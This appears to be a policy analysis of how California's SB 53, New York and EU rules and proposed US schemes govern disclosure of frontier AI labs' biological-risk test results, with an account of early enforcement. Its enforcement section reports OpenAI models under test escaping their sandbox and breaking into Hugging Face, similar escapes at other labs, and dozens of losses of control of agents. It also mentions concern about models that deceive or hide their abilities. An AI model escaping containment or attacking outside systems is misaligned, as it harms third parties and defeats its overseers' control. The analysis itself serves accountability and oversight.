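The act took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a lab inside a large corporation can't qualify as small.

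| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state confidential summaries on internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
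| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Face civil penalties under the act | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

A lab with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue would therefore owe the public no biological results, however capable its model.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk determines which biological findings matter. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer might use this exclusion to disregard a test that measures only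 textbook knowledge, but it would be harder to apply to the long planning tasks in Anthropic's tests, where the model combines and adapts what is known.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines its capability thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has reached them and what safeguards follow. The company sets the thresholds itself, and they may have several tiers. The framework must also describe the company's approach to using outside evaluators and to managing risks from its internal use of models. Once published, the framework binds the company, so breaking a promise about biological safeguards violates state law.

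The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer's own framework sets out how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

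How much a company must disclose depends on the word "summaries", which the act does not define. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gave individual scores, expert ratings and several pages of reasoning, but a company could probably satisfy the same clause with a few paragraphs stating what it tested and what it concluded. The clause does not require details such as the score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test or the biologists' median rating of 2.

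The duty also depends on deployment, which means making the model available to others for use. A preview limited to trusted partners would count if they were using the model for their own work, but access given mainly for testing would not. The act also does not require a company to update an earlier report. If a lab found three months after a release that better prompting had pushed the model over a biological threshold, it would not have to publish the result until it deployed another frontier model or a substantially modified version.

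The act lets a company redact sensitive passages if it explains the redactions in general terms. No agency has to approve them in advance. But the company must keep the full version for five years, so investigators could later compare it with the public one.

Developers may not mislead anyone, on any material point, about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about how they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A lab would struggle to use this exemption if its staff had concluded that a model crossed the biological threshold and the lab then told the public it had not. A lab that honestly misread ambiguous results would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

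Large developers send confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opponents. The summaries are now exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may see them.

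This clause may miss some of the biological findings that supporters care about most, because it covers risk "resulting from internal use", while the main biological danger comes from outsiders who misuse a released or stolen model. A lab could argue that a high uplift result for an unreleased model is not an assessment of risk from internal use and so does not belong in the summary. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies must file even when nothing has changed, so officials may receive a steady stream of filings that contain little information.

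Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A test result does not trigger either deadline, because all four kinds of incident defined in the act involve actual harm or a model deceiving its developer. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed.

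Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for handling catastrophic risks who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general or a federal authority. This rule could protect a biologist who thought managers had understated a model's class. Such reports may be the state's best chance of learning that a published summary is wrong, since officials do not routinely receive the underlying results.

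Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passage. That is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold at which a company counts as large. Publicity and the cost of an investigation would probably deter a leading lab more than the fine.

### Does the class itself have to be public?

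SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to publish a model's risk classification. It mentions thresholds, assessments and results, but not classifications.

A large developer would still usually have trouble leaving out a model's class. It must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and it must summarize the results of assessments under that framework in its transparency report. If the framework sorts models into CB-1 and CB-2, the class is the most important result of the biological assessment. A summary that omitted it would arguably be incomplete and might be misleading.

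A company could avoid this in two ways. It could write a framework without named classes, so that it would have to report only a general judgment that the risk was acceptable. Or it could redact the class on grounds of public safety or national security. Redaction would be hard to justify for a label such as "High", which gives an attacker no technical help, but a company might claim that announcing the first model in an upper class would advertise it to people looking for such a model.

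A legislature could guarantee publication by adding one sentence to the act that requires developers to name each threshold they tested for and state whether the model had reached it. This would fit the act's "light-touch" design, because the company would still choose the thresholds. The required disclosure would also be more factual than an open-ended account of risk, which matters after the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling.

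### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws centered on published frameworks and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, describes it as quite similar to California's law, with two main differences. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and to include more detail in their frameworks.

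The shorter deadline would affect a biological finding only if the finding also counted as an incident. The demand for more detailed frameworks could matter more, because vague thresholds make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a published result should have put the model in a higher class.

The Illinois law is probably S.B. 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists that law with the California and New York acts as part of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. The spread of similar laws weakens the prediction that each state would impose a different system, although developers still have to meet two reporting deadlines.

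### Models below the computation threshold

All of California's duties to publish results depend on a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which may already be out of date. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

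The consequences for SB 53 are inferred from Kaplan's statement and the wording of the act, not taken from an official interpretation. A company remains a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the computation threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies separately to each "frontier model", and a model below the threshold is not one. If Kaplan's figures count computation the way the act does, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish biological results for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

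Other parts of the act have the same limit. The framework needs to cover only the developer's frontier models, and the ban on misleading statements refers to catastrophic risk from those models. The act only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The protection for employees is broader. It applies to risks from any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size, at a company that counts as a frontier developer. A tester at such a company could therefore report a dangerous biological finding about a smaller model to the attorney general, even if the company had no duty to publish it.

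This does not mean that any particular model, such as Mythos 5.1, falls below the line. The act also counts computation fairly broadly. A company that builds a new model by modifying an earlier one must add the computation used for the original training to that used for the changes. Anthropic might have counted differently, and if so, more of its models would qualify than Kaplan's statement suggests.

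The gap is likely to widen as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of biological ability halves each year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today could then be matched next year with 0.8 × 10^26. The second model would be as dangerous as the first, but its developer would not have to report on it.

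California can revise its computing threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Only the legislature can make the change, and the Reason Foundation questions whether the department will be able to persuade it. The European Union's safety duties, which include a confidential Model Report, start at 10^25 operations. If California adopted that threshold, its law would cover many more models, though the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the duty to publish results.

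A legislature could also require a large developer to report on any model, whatever its size, that reached one of the developer's own biological thresholds, rather than relying on computation alone. This would tie the duty to the danger that the public cares about. It would also let the developer influence whether the duty applied, because the developer writes the thresholds and decides how hard to test. Requiring a report when a model reached either a biological threshold or the computation figure would reduce that problem.

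### The first year of enforcement

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

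The dispute was over a few words in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project read them as requiring extra protection whenever a model reached High for cybersecurity, in case the model was misaligned and might deceive people or hide its abilities. OpenAI answered that the protection was necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. It had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, and had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

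Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

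The case concerned cybersecurity, but a dispute about biology could take the same form. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and a company and its critics could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful. The act's good-faith exemption would not settle such a dispute, because it covers misleading statements, not a company's failure to follow its framework. But the episode also supports the case for publication, since the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's classification.

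A much more serious event in July 2026 exposed a limit in the act. OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack triggered none of California's disclosure rules. This is partly because the act counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody reported either.

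OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point to this as a success, and it fits the theory that companies speak more freely when others do too. In August, OpenAI became the first major lab to seek changes to SB 53, asking California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal covered conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, but would have added nothing on biological findings.

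California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

The suit does not name SB 53 as one of its main legal grounds. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in its caption. Bonta could still use SB 53 as a supporting argument, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other statutes, but his case does not depend on the duty to publish.

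The remedies Bonta wants may partly explain his choice of law. He has asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Under SB 53, a developer that fails to publish, report or follow its framework faces only a civil penalty. The Unfair Competition Law has much smaller fines, at $2,500 per violation per defendant, but lets the state seek a court order.

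Bonta's most relevant allegation for disclosure policy is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of them. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and that every major lab faces the same challenge.

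These contested claims concern incidents in cybersecurity tests and do not show that OpenAI has withheld biological results, but they illustrate how the state might discover such an omission under present law. An investigator would have to suspect that a published summary was incomplete, demand the records behind it, and then persuade a court that the missing result made the summary misleading. A lab whose summary was brief but accurate would face little risk from that process, even if it had left out the scores that showed how close its model came to the next class.

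## The case for reporting to government instead of the public

The main practical advantage of requiring labs to report dangerous findings to officials in detail, and to the public only in outline, is that a regulator that routinely receives the full results can check for omissions itself. California's investigators have to suspect that a lab's summary is incomplete before they can demand the records behind it.

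Supporters also argue that officials can act on the information. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that governments that learn of a dangerous capability early can evaluate its likely impact, repair weak points in society's defenses, adjust domestic policy and track developments abroad. After a biological finding, that could mean tightening checks on DNA orders or starting work on a vaccine. Such measures take much longer than fixing software, so a few months' warning could be valuable.

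Confidential filing also weakens two objections to publication, because a lab can give officials its test methods and the model's raw answers without exposing them to attackers or competitors. A law can therefore require far more detail than it could reasonably require in public. The argument is less convincing for the model's risk class, which OpenAI and Anthropic already announce.

### What labs must file in Europe

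The European Union has the most developed system of reporting to government. Under its AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules, grants a waiver.

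Independent experts drafted the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how a company can meet the four duties. Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, though according to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

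Every signatory to the Code must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The definition of these risks includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. These two effects roughly correspond to the lower and upper classes that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

Signatories must first write a safety framework that defines and justifies their own risk tiers. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. If a company uses tiers for biological risk, it must also estimate in the framework when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution. This would tell officials how soon a lab expects to reach a higher biological risk tier, which outsiders can now only guess.

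The company then files a Model Report for each covered model. The AI Office receives far more than the Code requires a company to publish:

| | Sent to the AI Office | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, scoring, prompting methods and any human baselines | A high-level description |
| Samples of the model's work | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | No specific requirement |
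| Decision to accept the risk | The company's justification and the conditions that would undermine it | No specific requirement |
| Outside reviews | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, subject to existing confidentiality duties | No specific requirement |
| Safeguards | A description of every safety and security measure | A high-level description |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Anything that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information |

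The random samples let officials read what the model wrote instead of relying on the lab's account of it. With only five samples, however, they could easily miss a dangerous answer. If a model gave a dangerously useful answer in 5% of its attempts, five random samples would include at least one only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Officials would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

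The Code also covers findings made after a release, which California's act largely leaves out. If a new result materially undermines the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the lab must update the Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Labs must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities have not changed or a better model will replace it within a month.

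The AI Office gets little or no advance warning. A Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may receive it on launch day. A company acting in good faith can file the full report up to 15 business days late, but must meanwhile provide an interim version with its justification for accepting the risk and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The Code does not require detailed test results in the interim version, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before any official sees its biological scores.

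### What the public gets

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks they have already found acceptable.

Under this wording, publication depends on whether it helps manage risk, and the public has no separate right to know. A lab could argue that announcing a biological class would not reduce the danger once the AI Office has the full report. The opposite reading is also plausible, because hospitals, DNA suppliers and outside scientists may be able to help assess or reduce biological risk, but only if they have the information.

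California roughly reverses the EU's priorities, requiring labs to publish a summary of their results and to file confidential reports only on risks from internal use. A lab that sells a large enough model in both places has to publish a summary for California and file the full results with the EU, so lawmakers can require reporting to both the public and government.

### Companies that did not sign

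The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed, though the Commission notes that new signatures may take time to appear.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen, it must show its compliance through "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. They also warn that a non-signatory may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

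This gives non-signatories a reason to produce something close to a Model Report, but the Code's promises do not bind them. Meta, for example, could propose a different way to document its biological tests, and the AI Office would have to decide whether it was good enough. Officials may therefore find it harder to compare a non-signatory's results with those of its rivals.

Specialized biological models may also fall outside the rules. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the developer of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. But they find the AI Act's wording ambiguous about whether such a model counts as "general-purpose". A model could be poor at conversation but very useful to a skilled attacker, and its developer might have no obligations to the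 AI Office.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

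The Commission can also take a model off the market. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, but it would do little about one whose weights people had already downloaded.

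The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the subjects in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how labs prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another that carries the threat of a fine.

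A second round followed the summer's hacking incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This is evidence for a legal duty to report, because voluntary cooperation did not give the regulator what it thought it needed.

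None of the subjects Virkkunen listed was specifically biological, so these requests are little guide to how the AI Office would handle a dangerous virology result. They have also exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin's outlet said this exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts questioning how far the powers extend.

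The exemption matters for biology because labs make most of their biological findings before release. If a lab found that an unreleased model had crossed its upper threshold and kept the model in-house, the Model Report would never come due under the Code. The AI Office might then know less about that model than about weaker ones on sale.

### Making the reports comparable

Even a complete file is hard to use if every lab measures something different. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which the AI policy research group published in October 2026, identifies three obstacles to effective oversight:

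- Labs use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so officials struggle to compare their biological results.
- Evaluations concentrate on the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as trusted access programs.
- Officials have limited information about how labs monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings before and after release.

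GovAI recommends reporting biological uplift in a standardized format. This would help because labs use different baselines. OpenAI defines its High class relative to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's expert reviewers use textbooks and a simple web search as their baseline.

In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with textbooks alone, 20% with a search engine and 30% with a new model. A lab could accurately report that its model tripled the success rate compared with textbooks, while another lab with identical results could report that its model raised the rate by half compared with a search engine. Officials could rank the two models only if a common format specified the baseline, the participants' level of training and the task.

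Another priority is for labs to state in advance what they will do when a model reaches each capability threshold. At present, officials may not be able to tell from a model's class which safeguards apply, as with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. With these commitments, the AI Office could check whether a lab had taken the promised action in response to a finding, without having to settle whether the finding was correct.

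GovAI's other three priorities are for labs to evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programs, to set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release, and to report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at misuse. The last needs more groundwork because researchers have no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

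Labs could adopt many of these recommendations to meet the Code's general requirements, but some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Standardization also has drawbacks, because a fixed test can stop being useful and a lab that must report a particular number has an incentive to improve that number. It would be safer to standardize how labs report uplift while letting them add new tests.

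### The American order and what replaced it

The United States briefly had a reporting rule of its own. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to give the federal government their safety test results and information about their training plans and the security of their model weights. These included models that could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make biological and other weapons.

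The reporting duty started at 10^26 operations for most models but at only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold would have covered the kind of specialized systems that Qureshi and colleagues worry about in Europe. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized a proposed rule to require regular reports. A future president could restore a similar duty just as quickly, but labs and officials would have more reason to invest in a reporting system if Congress wrote it into law.

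O’Brien and colleagues thought the order had weaknesses even while it was in force. They found problems of coordination that limited the government's use of the information it collected, and no clear owner for some of the newer risks. Their alternative borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw privately tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. It would work in four steps:

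1. A "finder", such as an AI developer or an independent researcher, obtains evidence that a model has a dangerous capability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator within the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", mainly groups of government agencies with a designated lead for each kind of risk.
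4. The defenders investigate and prepare a response, with as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge.

In one of the proposal's examples, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. The government tracks the progress and gradually develops countermeasures. No regulator could recall the tool once people had copied it, so the only useful response would come from agencies that can strengthen society's defenses.

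The proposal from O'Brien and colleagues improves on the European system by giving one body the job of deciding which agencies need to know about a finding. Under the Code, developers send Model Reports to the AI Office, whose powers cover developers and their models. The office can order a lab to add safeguards, but it does not run hospitals or vaccine programs.

Biological findings differ from software flaws, which a company can usually patch before safely publishing the details. A model's knowledge of virology has no equivalent patch once the weights are public, and a vaccine may take years. Confidentiality meant to be temporary could therefore last indefinitely, so the proposal would need a rule for when the public learns of a finding.

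The system would also depend on a clear definition of what to report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed considered existing definitions too vague. If the definition is vague, companies might send officials too many trivial reports to avoid liability, or withhold reports they fear legal protections won't cover. The proposal cites the US hotline for child sexual abuse material as a reporting system that has had trouble managing what it receives.

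### Testing by government institutes

Governments can also test models themselves. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, has tested models under similar voluntary arrangements. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including their biological capabilities, and published accounts of the results.

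Officials who test a model directly can try prompts that the lab did not think of, which they cannot do with a written report. They may also know things about real attackers that the lab does not. Access before release lets them raise a problem while the lab can still fix it, which the European filing deadline does not guarantee.

The weakness of these agreements is that they depend on the labs' consent. Neither institute can compel a company to submit a model or stop it from launching one. Officials can still have influence without formal powers. OpenAI agreed to start GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the US government's request, but a company under more commercial pressure might refuse.

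### Can officials handle the information?

The value of a reporting duty depends on the people who read the reports. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. They have to cover cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control as well as biology. A report as long as a modern system card, with test transcripts attached, could take a specialist weeks to review, and labs now release major models every few months.

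The AI Office has hired outside help. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the office, as part of a consortium led by the research organization FAR.AI. The staffing problem is therefore less serious than it appears from the number 36 alone, but the outside experts come from a small pool. SecureBio already had a similar contract with CAISI and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. GovAI, which has advised the AI Office on how to improve its oversight, belongs to the same consortium.

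Security clearances could narrow the pool further. Officials need a clearance to compare a model's answers with classified intelligence about weapons programs, and so do any outside biologists who help them. A government can avoid some of this by having uncleared scientists judge the model's general ability while a smaller cleared group handles the sensitive comparisons.

National security law could also keep European officials from seeing the findings they would most want to see. The Code allows a company to redact its Model Report where national security laws that bind the company require it. If the US government classified an American lab's most alarming biological result, the AI Office could receive a report without that result.

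Reports could also leak. The AI Act imposes confidentiality duties on officials, and the Code allows companies to submit reports through a secure channel that the AI Office chooses. But every additional copy can be stolen, and an office that holds detailed biological results from several labs is an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The random samples are probably the most sensitive part, because they may contain the answers that a lab's safeguards are meant to block. For the most dangerous material, officials could inspect the transcripts at the lab and keep only their conclusions.

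### Who checks the regulator

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to hold labs and regulators accountable. Under a purely confidential system, the Midas Project could not have accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and outsiders could not have known whether officials had noticed the problem. A regulator that accepted a weak justification because of overwork or political pressure would face little risk of embarrassment.

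The EU has some protection against this. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could bring it information a lab left out of its report. Two outside bodies also follow its work. The Advisory Forum, co-chaired by members from a civil society group and a technology company, heard an update on enforcement on November 16, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A panel of scientific experts met in person for the first time a week later, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

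These bodies are still new, and a general briefing on enforcement can't replace reading the reports. Elected politicians can also be left out. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Publication had alerted a politician who could then pressure the regulator.

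A government could keep the dangerous details confidential and still let the public judge its performance. It could publish the date of each report, the risk class the lab assigned, whether officials agreed, and what they required the lab to change. This information would not help someone build a weapon, but it would show whether the regulator was acting on the reports it received. Outsiders would still have to trust the regulator's reading of the evidence.

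## The case for independent checking alongside disclosure

Even an unredacted file gives a regulator only the lab's own account of tests that the lab designed and ran. If the lab's staff prompted the model poorly, or stopped testing when the results looked reassuring, the lab could report everything honestly and still understate the danger. Advocates of independent checking want someone outside the company to test the model, see what the company removed from its public documents, and get a response when something is wrong. They generally support disclosure too, but think a lab's report proves little without this check.

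### What California's law leaves unchecked

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI objects that the law has no system for verifying that companies keep their commitments, no minimum standard for those commitments, no quick way to update the rules and no emergency response. Enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so ARI fears it will catch only fairly egregious cases.

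The law's first year fits that description. The Midas Project built its complaint from documents OpenAI had published, and Attorney General Bonta's investigation followed an attack that was already public. Neither case began with an outsider checking a lab's test results.

ARI also cites the governor's expert group, which used the history of tobacco to argue that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent parties must validate an industry's claims. Tobacco companies publicly disputed dangers that their own research had confirmed. There is no public evidence that an AI lab has done the same with a biological result, but independent verification could also catch capabilities that an honest tester missed.

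ARI's most serious complaint is that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. This is slightly overstated, because a large developer must follow its own safety framework, which may include safeguards. But as ARI points out, a company could promise almost nothing in its framework, or drop a promise by publishing a new version.

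SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* applies a similar argument to biology. The title refers to Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws pushed AI hacking to the top of the US policy agenda. When Anthropic released Fable, the version for general use, officials worried that people would get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions.

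SecureBio fears that officials would improvise in the same way after an alarming biological finding, but with less evidence. An AI model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, so testers can see whether the attack works. A biological plan still has to succeed in a laboratory, and SecureBio expects the danger to grow gradually, without a single clear threshold.

Some labs already let outsiders test their models for biological risks, but the access varies, the companies often set the scope, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. SecureBio wants the federal government to require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses, and to offer liability protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it reveals. It also wants standard tests, run in the same configuration, so that scores are comparable across models.

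A purchasing rule would be easier to introduce than a general mandate because a government can set conditions for its own suppliers, but a lab that did not want government business could ignore it. SecureBio does this kind of testing and would probably gain work from such a rule. Virginia has begun studying an even weaker version, in which companies would volunteer for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

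### Levels of access

How much an independent evaluator can learn depends on the access the lab provides. With an ordinary customer account, an evaluator can test only whether the safeguards hold. To measure the capability itself, the evaluator needs a copy of the model without safeguards (a "railfree" or "helpful-only" copy). Copies with only some of the safeguards switched off let the evaluator find out how well each layer works alone.

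None of this shows whether the lab's own tests were any good. To judge that, an evaluator needs internal records, such as unredacted reports and raw transcripts, and the chance to question staff. An evaluator who works inside the company can also watch the lab make decisions, including those about unannounced models.

Anthropic has committed to this last kind of access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have "employee-like access". He adds that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry.

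Giving evaluators deeper access carries more risk for the lab. A thief could use a copy of the model without safeguards to get the help those safeguards are meant to block, and internal records contain trade secrets. A law that required "independent evaluation" without specifying the level of access would let labs offer the cheapest and safest kind, which is also the least informative.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

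SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's current flagship model shows how much the level of access matters. SecureBio received several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off, a railfree one, and others with the full safeguards customers would get. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
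|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio receives access |
| October 30 | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |
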